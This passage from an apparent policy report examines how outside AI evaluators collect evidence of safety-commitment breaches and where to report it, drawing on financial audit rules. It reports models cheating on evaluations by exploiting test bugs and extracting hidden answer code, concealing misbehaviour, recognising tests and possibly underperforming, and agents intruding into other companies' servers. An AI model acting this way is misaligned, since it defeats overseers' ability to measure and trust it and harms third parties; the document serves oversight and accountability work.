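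The model often cheated, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

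METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its test suite had few tasks at this level. Even after METR expanded the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The method gives narrower intervals for weaker models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

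Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success would rank it much higher. The standard scoring makes sense if the purpose is to measure honest software work, but if a framework is concerned with what a model could do to a computer system, finding a way around the rules may be part of the danger. If a framework required a safeguard at a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold or far above it depending on how cheating was scored, which the framework might not mention.

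METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment seems reasonable, but someone investigating OpenAI would want to check those scores independently.

### Checkpoints and access

A bank can confirm in June how much money an account held on 31 December, but an evaluator may be unable to repeat a test on a checkpoint that the developer has replaced or withdrawn. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and the users' behaviour change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding when those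 assumptions no longer hold. A suspected violation is a claim about the past, so a later update doesn't make it less true, but the update may remove the only means of checking it.

The developer can prevent this by keeping the old checkpoint available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends stable access to the same model, even after newer versions appear, so that evaluators can replicate results and developers can't report only their best runs. It also found that evaluators usually get days of access rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

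OpenAI gave SecureBio a similarly short time to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the two had agreed on five business days and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but it then received four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that limits on how many requests an evaluator may send can also prevent statistically significant results. The evaluator with 12 successes might have stopped at 20 runs because the developer allowed no more. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible words could help evaluators get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

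Evaluators who test a model on the developer's servers depend on the developer in a way that auditors avoid when they contact a company's bank. The PCAOB tells auditors not to exchange these messages through an intermediary whose controls the company could override. An evaluator who uses the developer's API generally has to trust that the model answering is the checkpoint named in the contract. Embedded assessors may be able to check this in the developer's systems, if their access allows it.

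Developers may also control what evaluators can say. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. A published evaluation that contains no criticism may therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator had none.

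### Models that recognise a test

The PCAOB cautions auditors that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching. AI evaluators have a similar problem with models. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation.

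Test awareness weakens some results more than others. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might deliberately perform badly, but it can't demonstrate a skill it lacks unless it cheats. Successes are therefore stronger evidence than failures, once the evaluator has read the transcripts and ruled out cheating. In the hypothetical, test awareness would give the evaluator more reason to distrust the developer's 35% than its own 60%.

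Tests of a model's behaviour are harder to interpret than financial evidence. A model may behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched, and misbehaviour seen in an artificial scenario may never occur in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings of a test. He also thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

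GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The argument is sensible, but it leaves evaluators without a clear way to interpret a clean result. METR added that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle the matter, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

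Records of ordinary use offer a partial solution, because they show how a model acted when nobody had designed the situation as a test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse problems. Evaluators would need the developer's incident logs to do this.

### Evidence that could cause harm

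A transcript in which a model writes a working exploit might help someone attack a hospital, whereas a bank statement may embarrass a company but wouldn't help anyone carry out such an attack. The prompt that defeated a safeguard can be just as dangerous as the transcript, especially if the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list bypass strategies and flaws in safety filters among the information that could help adversaries if it leaked.

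This makes it hard to convince others of a suspected violation. Scientists normally support a claim by publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test. The international network agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version.

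An evaluator can often separate the dangerous parts of the evidence from the parts that are relevant to the promise. To assess a claim that the model succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, a public reader needs the number of runs, the type of task and the scoring rules. A technical expert at an authority may need to see the exploits to check that they worked, and could examine them on the evaluator's premises without taking copies. Everyone else must trust that expert, so some doubt will remain.

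### Auditors also rely on judgement

The auditor has the easier job in the example of a recorded sale, but that example is one of the simplest in accounting. A bank must estimate how many of its current borrowers will fail to repay their loans, and no document contains the answer. PCAOB's *AS 2501* describes accounting estimates as generally involving subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty. These estimates are often among the riskiest parts of an audit, according to PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, partly because managers may prefer certain answers.

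An auditor can test an estimate in three ways, each with a counterpart in AI evaluation. One is to check the company's methods, data and assumptions, just as an AI evaluator checks how the developer prompted the model and scored its answers. Another is to make an independent estimate, which may be a range if it includes only reasonable outcomes and rests on sufficient evidence. The evaluator attempts this with 20 runs, though an auditor would probably find a range of 36% to 81% too wide to be useful.

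The auditor can also look at what happened later. If many borrowers default in February, the bank's December estimate of loan losses may have been too low, unless conditions changed in between. Similarly, if a released model carries out attacks that the developer thought it couldn't, the evaluator has reason to revisit the original tests, but must first check that the developer hasn't updated the model or given it new tools since then.

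Auditors may also anchor on the company's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that agrees with it. An AI evaluator who knows that the developer measured 35% could make the same mistake, for example by improving the prompts until the score reaches about 35% and then stopping. One precaution is to choose the elicitation method before seeing the developer's result.

Audits of internal control are even closer to the evaluation of safety practices. They examine whether a company's procedures would prevent or detect errors. The PCAOB says that a material weakness may exist even when the financial statements contain no material misstatement. The AI equivalent is a skipped safety test on a harmless model. Auditors again use judgement when they decide where to look. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* directs them to the areas of highest risk and lets them leave out controls whose failure would create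 no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

Like evidence from model behaviour, financial evidence is uncertain, because auditors rely on samples and estimates, and people may act differently when observed. But auditors have had much longer to agree on methods, can often consult a bank or customer that the company doesn't control, and can refuse to give a clean opinion if the company withholds what they need. AI evaluators are still developing their methods and rarely have the other two advantages.

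### Why a breach usually needs both kinds of evidence

Process evidence in AI is much more like ordinary audit evidence. It might include a server log showing when each test ran and on which checkpoint, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or a message about an unwelcome result. The PCAOB uses examining records for signs of authorisation as its example of testing a control by inspection. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as models, because testing models alone cannot verify all of a company's safety claims.

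An evaluator can weigh this material much as an auditor would. A log created automatically during the test is usually better evidence than an engineer's memory of it six months later. If the developer supplies only an extract, the evaluator should check that it is complete. If the run numbers in a log jump from 140 to 181, there may be an innocent explanation, but someone should provide it. A missing record doesn't prove that the event never happened. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that may have been properly authorised even though there is no sign of the required approval.

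Suppose the logs in the hypothetical show 70 successes in 200 runs, which the developer carried out using the method in its framework. The evaluator has then found a disagreement about elicitation, and perhaps a poorly designed threshold. Suppose instead the logs show that staff first measured 58%, switched to a weaker test, got 35%, and reported only the second result to the people approving the release. The evaluator's 12 successes then matter much more, because they support the measurement that staff left out.

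Even then, the logs alone might mislead. Staff could have had a good reason to discard the 58%, such as a bug that let the model read the answers. The evaluator's runs help to test that explanation if they used an environment without the bug. The logs show what the developer knew when it made the decision, which later testing cannot establish.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, too, better tests could have shown whether the model had long-range autonomy, but not when OpenAI's staff noticed the ambiguity in the framework.

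Some breaches need only one kind of evidence. If nobody ran a test that a framework requires, or a developer published a report late, records and interviews may prove the breach without any information about the model's behaviour. Behavioural evidence alone could be enough if a developer promised that no released model would exceed a particular score on a particular public test, and specified the version, settings and scoring. An evaluator could then prove a breach by running that test enough times on the released model. Few thresholds for dangerous capabilities are likely to be so simple.

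An evaluator needs much less evidence to form a reasonable suspicion than to prove a breach. The 12 successes justify asking the developer how it arrived at 35%. If the evaluator used the developer's settings and confirmed that the safeguard was missing, they could also support a reasonable belief that the developer broke its framework. If the evaluator allowed more attempts or better tools, the case is weaker until someone shows that the framework called for them.

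### What the evidence file should contain

Recipients may examine a report months later, when the evaluator has lost access and the developer has replaced the model. The evaluator should therefore start the file on the first day of an engagement, before suspecting a violation.

| Item | What to preserve |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identity | The version name, the dates of access and any statement by the developer about how the checkpoint relates to the released model |
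| Settings | Prompts, tools, attempts per task, computing budget, internet access and active safeguards |
| Transcripts | The complete record of every run, including failures and runs that stopped early |
| Scoring method | The definition of success, the treatment of cheating and the date on which the evaluator chose them |
| Number of runs | The number planned, the number completed and the reason for each exclusion |
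| Access limits | The time allowed, caps on requests, refusals by the developer and its rights to review or redact |
| Custody | Who collected each item, when and how, where it has been since, and who could have changed it |

A recipient with this information could recalculate the interval, apply a different rule for cheating or judge whether elicitation explains the gap. The file should also include any findings that weaken the evaluator's case. If an earlier set of 20 runs produced only six successes, omitting it would be the same kind of selective reporting that the evaluator suspects the developer of.

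Test environments can contain faults that nobody notices at the time. During an evaluation by the testing company Irregular, the instructions wrongly stated that an OpenAI model had no internet access. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site. A commentary in SC Media argues that customers should be able to find out later whether a fault like this affected their runs. It calls for a dated record of each run that includes the version of the testing software, the network policy and the safeguards in use. An evaluator who has accused a developer needs the same record, because one faulty configuration could account for all 12 successes.

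The evaluator can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the evaluator deposits the hashes with a third party on the day of the test, it can later show that the transcripts haven't changed. This also works for dangerous material that the evaluator must keep locked away. A hash can't prove that a transcript was originally accurate, so the evaluator should still record who ran the test and who else was present.

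Process evidence is harder to preserve, since embedded assessors may have to work on devices that never leave the developer's building. Taking copies without permission could breach their contract and expose other people's confidential information. If their agreement allows it, they can instead write a dated note that identifies the document, its location, its author and what it appeared to show. They can also ask the developer in writing to keep the original. An authority with the power to demand documents would then know which one to request.

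## Reporting to the developer, its board, other companies or the public

An evaluator with an evidence file has to decide who should see it first. Ideally, the recipient can act on the problem and had no part in causing it. These criteria often conflict because those who caused the problem may be best able to fix it.

### The team under test

The engineers who run a safeguard can repair it faster than anyone else. In March 2026, the METR employee testing Anthropic's agent monitoring found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Reporting the bug to the board first would almost certainly have delayed the fix.

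The team can also explain a surprising result. In the example of the disputed hacking score, the engineers could quickly tell the evaluator whether they had allowed one attempt per task or two. This makes them the right people to approach first about a flaw in a model or safeguard, or about a routine question on a test.

The team is a poor choice for a first report if its own members may have broken a commitment. Suppose again that staff measured a success rate of 58%, switched to a weaker test that gave 35%, and passed on only the lower figure. If the evaluator asks them about the 58%, they learn what the evaluator knows and have time to prepare a story or alter the records. They may also work out which colleague told the evaluator. This is a serious risk because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management.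 The evaluator can reduce both risks by routinely requesting the logs of every run, without mentioning the 58%.

### The escalation ladder

METR's March assessment did not test what happens when a developer refuses to act. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal escalation process in case Anthropic declined to fix the faults. The engagement was a one-off with a follow-up only tentatively planned, so METR had no guaranteed chance to check later that the repairs still worked.

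The ladder that Charnock and colleagues propose for such cases runs from a senior safety employee to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. They weigh each step against having no procedure at all:

| Arrangement | Main reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No formal procedure | The developer can use its existing processes and may agree to an assessment more readily | Serious findings may never reach senior decision-makers |
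| Senior safety employee | One named person must review the findings and oversee the response | That person may play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it |
| Board or other oversight body | People with more authority can step in when management fails | The body may lack independence or the power to compel action |
| Government body | An outside authority may be able to investigate and require changes | Developers may be less willing to admit evaluators |

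They give potential legal violations and imminent threats to safety as examples of cases to take to a government body. They expect this step to be difficult to establish while embedded assessments remain voluntary.

The ladder doesn't include criteria for when an evaluator should move up. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, calling the trigger criteria "an important design question, but one we do not examine here". This is a significant gap because a developer and an evaluator will often disagree about whether a concern is serious, or whether the developer has resolved it. On a short engagement, the evaluator may not learn whether the developer fixed a problem until the next review.

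An assessment agreement could avoid many of these arguments by setting triggers for escalation that both sides can check. For example, the evaluator could report to the next level if the current recipient approved the conduct or did not reply in writing within ten working days. An imminent release could justify going straight to the board. So could a material breach, even if the safety officer had already dealt with it.

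### The safety officer and the board

Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of a suitable senior employee. Such an officer should be able to collect records from several teams and order a missing test, and is therefore the best first recipient for most suspicions about a team's conduct.

However, the officer may have something to hide if they approved the release. They may also have decided what an ambiguous commitment meant. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, whoever approved OpenAI's reading of its framework would be a poor judge of whether that reading was right.

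If the suspicion involves the safety officer or the chief executive, the evaluator should start with the board or an equivalent body. Directors can overrule executives and commission an outside investigation, but they are likely to know less about the technical details and take longer to respond. Even directors who had no part in the suspected violation may worry about lawsuits, investors or a planned share sale, so an evaluator can't assume they will want the facts to come out.

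The evaluator should report a suspected violation in writing. Otherwise it may be impossible to establish later what the recipient knew, or when. The officer and the board may prefer a conversation, because a court can demand a document. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues use the case to show why developers may fear legal risks from what evaluators record.

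### Other developers and coordinated disclosure

Other developers may need to hear about a flaw because a technique that defeats one company's model often works on similar models. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one affected developer. In 2025, they and 32 co-authors proposed a remedy based on coordinated disclosure, the usual way of reporting software flaws. A security researcher tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The delay protects users from attackers who would exploit the flaw, and the deadline discourages the maker from postponing the repair indefinitely.

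Under the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, gives timestamps, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names any policies it violates. Tags would help developers decide what to fix first. If the flaw lies in a model's outputs, Longpre and Appel also want figures for how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. An evaluator could take most of this information from the evidence file.

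Longpre and Appel propose sending reports to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to everyone who needs to act, such as data suppliers and the developers of other affected systems. When several systems share a flaw, it is harder to decide when to publish, because a report published once the first developer has fixed its model could help people attack the others. Longpre and Appel also ask developers to accept anonymous reports and to extend their bug bounties, many of which cover only security flaws, to safety and trustworthiness problems.

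A competitor that receives such a report can check its own models for the same flaw and fix them. But it may want to hide that it has the flaw, and it would probably welcome details of how a rival's system works. The centre should therefore send each company only what it needs to find and fix the problem.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would go further and require rivals to act on an evaluator's findings. In one version, a single auditor tests models from several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. Every participant would therefore have to learn about a failure at any one company. This could work for a dangerous capability, which an auditor can measure without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

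An evaluator should almost never report a suspected violation to a rival developer first. The rival can't inspect the other company's records, it has a commercial reason to believe the worst, and telling it would probably breach the evaluator's contract. This changes if another company is in danger. An evaluator who discovered that a developer's agents were breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, should make sure the target is warned immediately, before working out whether the developer also broke a commitment.

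### Flaws and conduct

Coordinated disclosure works best when the maker of a product wants to repair it. The maker can reproduce the flaw, release a fix and let the researcher confirm that it works. If an evaluator reports that managers released a model without a required test, the developer can run the test now, but closing the report at that point would leave the suspected violation unexamined.

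Withholding news of a jailbreak for ninety days gives engineers time to fix it before attackers learn of it. When the problem is a skipped test, the same delay gives the people responsible time to agree on an explanation, and the public may go on using the model without knowing that it was skipped. A disclosure centre also offers little help with a skipped test, because other developers don't have the same fault to fix.

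Many cases involve both a flaw in the system and someone's conduct. If an evaluator finds that a promised safeguard is missing, they should tell the team immediately so that it can add one, but they can take the question of who approved the release to the safety officer or the board. Telling the team will probably alert anyone with something to hide, so the evaluator should first record the state of the system if they can do so without leaving users at risk. They should also give the developer a deadline to respond about the conduct, which makes a private report harder to ignore.

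### Publication and redaction rights

The public can put pressure on a developer that ignored a private report, and outside experts can criticise the evaluator's reasoning. But the public can't demand documents or interview staff, and a few readers would misuse a working exploit. An early accusation may harm an innocent company or warn a guilty one. Publishing first therefore makes most sense when the evidence is already public, as it was when the Midas Project compared OpenAI's system card with the company's own framework.

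An evaluator who relies on confidential evidence also needs permission to publish it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two have publication rights like METR's.

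A developer may have broad rights to restrict an external review and not use them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms let Anthropic redact any passage or veto the whole review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

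The next month, Anthropic redacted far more. It had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing and had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

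Terms like these still allow some public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day under the same redaction right, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. To Anthropic's credit, this conclusion appeared. But METR was disputing a technical judgement, not accusing the company of breaking a promise, and a developer might use the same right differently if it faced a fine.

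Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to admit evaluators, but it would be a serious mistake for suspected violations, because the developer could suppress the finding that the public most needed to see.

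### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much the terms of an engagement can limit what evaluators learn. On 29 July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

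Over the three visits, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents at work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not question the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to that model.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would need to include running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI provided the interviews and most of the relevant records. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen during training.

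The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the rest. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

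A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and thought the law should require it after serious incidents if companies did not offer it voluntarily. METR, however, called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period.

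The scope of the investigation probably mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could explain a good deal about how the agents behaved, but it wasn't their job to determine whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments, so their report doesn't clear the company of a violation.

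### Whether the developer should hear first

The work at OpenAI is also good evidence for showing findings to the developer before anyone else. The investigators began with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in an early draft of their report, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and they significantly expanded and revised the report. If they had published the early draft, readers would have had a less complete account and OpenAI would have had reason to dispute it.

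Reporting to the developer can also get a problem fixed quickly, as Anthropic's repair in March showed. A developer that first hears of a problem from a journalist might not invite the evaluator back, which could leave the public worse informed in the long run, even if that disclosure was justified.

But an evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a report. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. These considerations influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Its unusual candour gives some reason to trust those conclusions, but readers still can't tell which passages were affected.

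Telling the developer first can also cause delay. A company can keep promising one more dataset or meeting, and each request to wait may be reasonable on its own. Meanwhile, the model stays in use, the people who approved it can compare their recollections, and routine deletion may remove old logs even if nobody intends to hide anything.

On balance, an evaluator should normally report a suspected violation by letter to someone senior at the developer who had no part in the conduct. The conduct may have an innocent explanation that only the developer can provide, and an unfair accusation is hard to undo. Before sending the letter, the evaluator should secure the evidence they are entitled to keep and request the relevant records in the usual way. The letter should describe the suspected violation and ask for an explanation by a fixed date.

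That approach depends on finding a suitable person. If everyone with the authority to act was involved, or a warning would probably lead someone to destroy evidence, the evaluator has good reason to report in confidence straight to a public authority.

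## Whether reports should go confidentially to a regulator

Financial auditors have had rules on this question for decades that differ by country. An auditor in the United States reports a suspected illegal act to the client first, and the regulator may never hear of it. An auditor in South Africa must write to a regulator before the client has had time to fix the problem. In both countries the report stays confidential, though South African auditors usually have to tell the public later that they made one.

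### Section 10A: the company hears first

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies when an auditor becomes aware of information indicating that a listed company has or may have broken a law, or a rule with the force of law. The auditor must work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the company's accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell the appropriate level of management "as soon as practicable" and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knows.

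Most cases should end there. The auditor goes further only if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has dealt with it in good time, and the failure is serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or depart from the standard audit report. The auditor must then report these conclusions directly to the board. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

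These short deadlines apply only at the end of the process. Section 10A sets no fixed deadline for the auditor's inquiry or for management's response. A company that keeps promising to fix the problem could therefore delay a report for months, until the auditor concludes that the company has not taken "timely and appropriate" action.

GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review of the system by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that the reports are not public because they are meant to help the SEC enforce the law. They go in writing to the SEC's chief accountant, who forwards them to the enforcement staff. Section 10A also protects the audit firm from private lawsuits over the conclusions it sends to the SEC.

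### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

The SEC received only six of these reports between 1996, when the rule took effect, and December 1999. By 15 May 2003 it had received 29. At that point it was actively investigating ten of the companies, had brought actions against eight, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action.

The SEC still receives fewer than ten Section 10A reports a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025). US agencies generally need official approval before they collect information from ten or more people or companies a year, so the SEC let its approval for these reports lapse in 2021. It asked for the approval back only in case the number rises.

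The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that the most likely reason was that companies usually correct the problem once the auditor tells them about it. This is plausible, since a board that knows its auditor may go to the SEC has a good reason to act. But the Institute represents accountants and had not studied the question. The SEC had also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts. Six had settled, five with auditors accepting suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC and one with fines.

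Another figure from the review suggests that the SEC seldom depended on auditors to learn of wrongdoing. The SEC's enforcement division processed about 600 cases in one fiscal year, and about 23% of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing, compared with 29 auditors' reports in seven years. The comparison shows that a rule sending the regulator only unresolved cases will send it very few. It doesn't show how many reports were missing, because auditors may have known nothing about many of those cases or may have persuaded the company to act.

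### South Africa: the regulator hears first

South Africa's Auditing Profession Act of 2005 reverses the order. An auditor who has "reason to believe" that a "reportable irregularity" has occurred must report it in writing, "without delay", to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). A reportable irregularity is an unlawful act or omission by someone responsible for managing the company. It must also be fraudulent, amount to theft, be likely to cause material financial loss, or materially breach a duty of trust owed to the company or people such as its investors. Acts Online's *IoDSA Guidelines* (2025) describes recent advice to audit committees that restates this duty to report.

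Acts Online's *Duty to report on irregularities* gives the rest of the timetable. Within three days of reporting, the auditor must send the company's management board a copy, then try to discuss the report with the board and give it a chance to respond. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor must send IRBA a second report giving one of three opinions: that there was no irregularity, that it has stopped and the company has taken adequate steps over any loss, or that it is continuing. If it is continuing, IRBA must pass the details to the appropriate regulator for the company.

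IRBA's *Revised Guide for Registered Auditors* allows an auditor to investigate before making the first report, or to take legal advice if that doesn't take unreasonably long, but not to delay the report solely to let management correct the problem. IRBA cannot extend the 30-day period. The auditor does not have to be certain about the law, and the guide's model letter includes a statement that the auditor is unable to make a legal determination. Since 2021, the company has been unable to remove the auditor before the second report is submitted.

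The Act is less clear about how strong the evidence must be. It requires "reason to believe" for the first report and an "opinion" for the second, but Mondaq's *What are the evidentiary requirements for making an RI report* points out that it defines neither term, and IRBA's guide doesn't settle the question.

The company sees the report, but the auditor may not give it to shareholders, creditors or other outsiders. They learn of it from the published audit report, which must carry a notice that the auditor has reported an irregularity. The notice is required even if the company has since fixed the problem or the 30-day process is unfinished. The auditor omits it only after telling IRBA that there was no irregularity.

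### The European Union's two routes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* covers auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Article 12, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, requires them to "report promptly" to the authorities that supervise the company. A member state may choose a different authority to receive the report, as the version published by Better Regulation shows. The Article sets no deadline in days.

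legalblog.ie's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* summarises what triggers this duty: illegal behaviour, a threat to or doubt about the company's viability, or the auditor's decision to refuse an opinion or give an adverse or qualified one. It also describes a separate duty for suspected irregularities or fraud. There the auditor informs the company, asks it to act, and goes to the authorities if it doesn't. European auditors thus follow something like the American order when they suspect an irregularity, and something closer to the South African order when they uncover illegal conduct.

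| Rule | First to hear | Time limits | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 10A | Management and the audit committee | None until the auditor reports to the board; then one business day for the board and one more for the auditor | Nothing from the report itself |
| South African rule | The audit regulator | "Without delay"; copy to the company within three days; second report within 30 days | A notice in the audit report, unless the auditor concludes that there was no irregularity |
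| EU Article 12 | The company's supervisor or another chosen authority | "Promptly" | Nothing from the report itself, though an adverse opinion appears in the audit report |

Australia, like South Africa, requires reports before a breach is proved. Australian auditors must notify a regulator of suspected breaches, according to ASIC's *Auditor obligations* (2025).

An AI evaluator would find the American order harder to use than an auditor does. A listed company needs an audit opinion, so its auditor can put pressure on the board without involving anyone else. A developer can usually release a model without the evaluator's approval, and it can end the evaluator's access as soon as it hears of the suspicion. Reporting to a regulator early would partly solve this, but evaluators would then also need something like South Africa's ban on removing the auditor. A contract could bar the developer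 from reducing access between the first report and the second.

All these rules also apply only when someone may have broken a law. If a developer breaks a promise that no authority can enforce, an official who receives a confidential report may be unable to act on it. In that case, the evaluator can realistically report only to the developer's board or the public.

### The argument for confidentiality

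The argument that a suspected violation should go to a regulator, and at first to nobody else outside the developer, has four premises:

1. The suspicion may be wrong.
2. Publicity can do harm before anyone has established the facts.
3. The evidence may be dangerous or secret.
4. A regulator can compel the developer to produce records that the evaluator can't get.

A regulator's power to demand records is a good reason to send it the report, but it doesn't justify withholding the report from the public. The case for confidentiality therefore depends on the other premises, each of which is weaker in some circumstances.

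#### The suspicion may be wrong

Auditors' reports under Section 10A appear to be mostly well founded. Of the 29, 18 had led to an action or were still under investigation. The other 11 were closed, but not all were false alarms. Some of those companies had stopped trading, were no longer listed or had very few assets, and others had taken remedial steps that satisfied the SEC. But these suspicions had remained after the auditor's inquiry and the responses of management and the board. An AI evaluator's first suspicion has been tested much less, so it is probably more likely to be mistaken.

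Confidential reporting can also leave mistakes undetected. If the evaluator scored a test wrongly and the official who receives the report has no technical training, nobody may notice. An outside expert might have found the error quickly if the report had been published. The South African rule reduces this problem by requiring that the company receive a copy within three days and have a month to respond. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to give companies similar structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions.

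This premise is weak when the evidence is already public, as it was in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI could reply immediately, and there was no hidden evidence to protect anyone from, so asking the Midas Project to complain confidentially would not have served that purpose.

#### Publicity can do harm before proof

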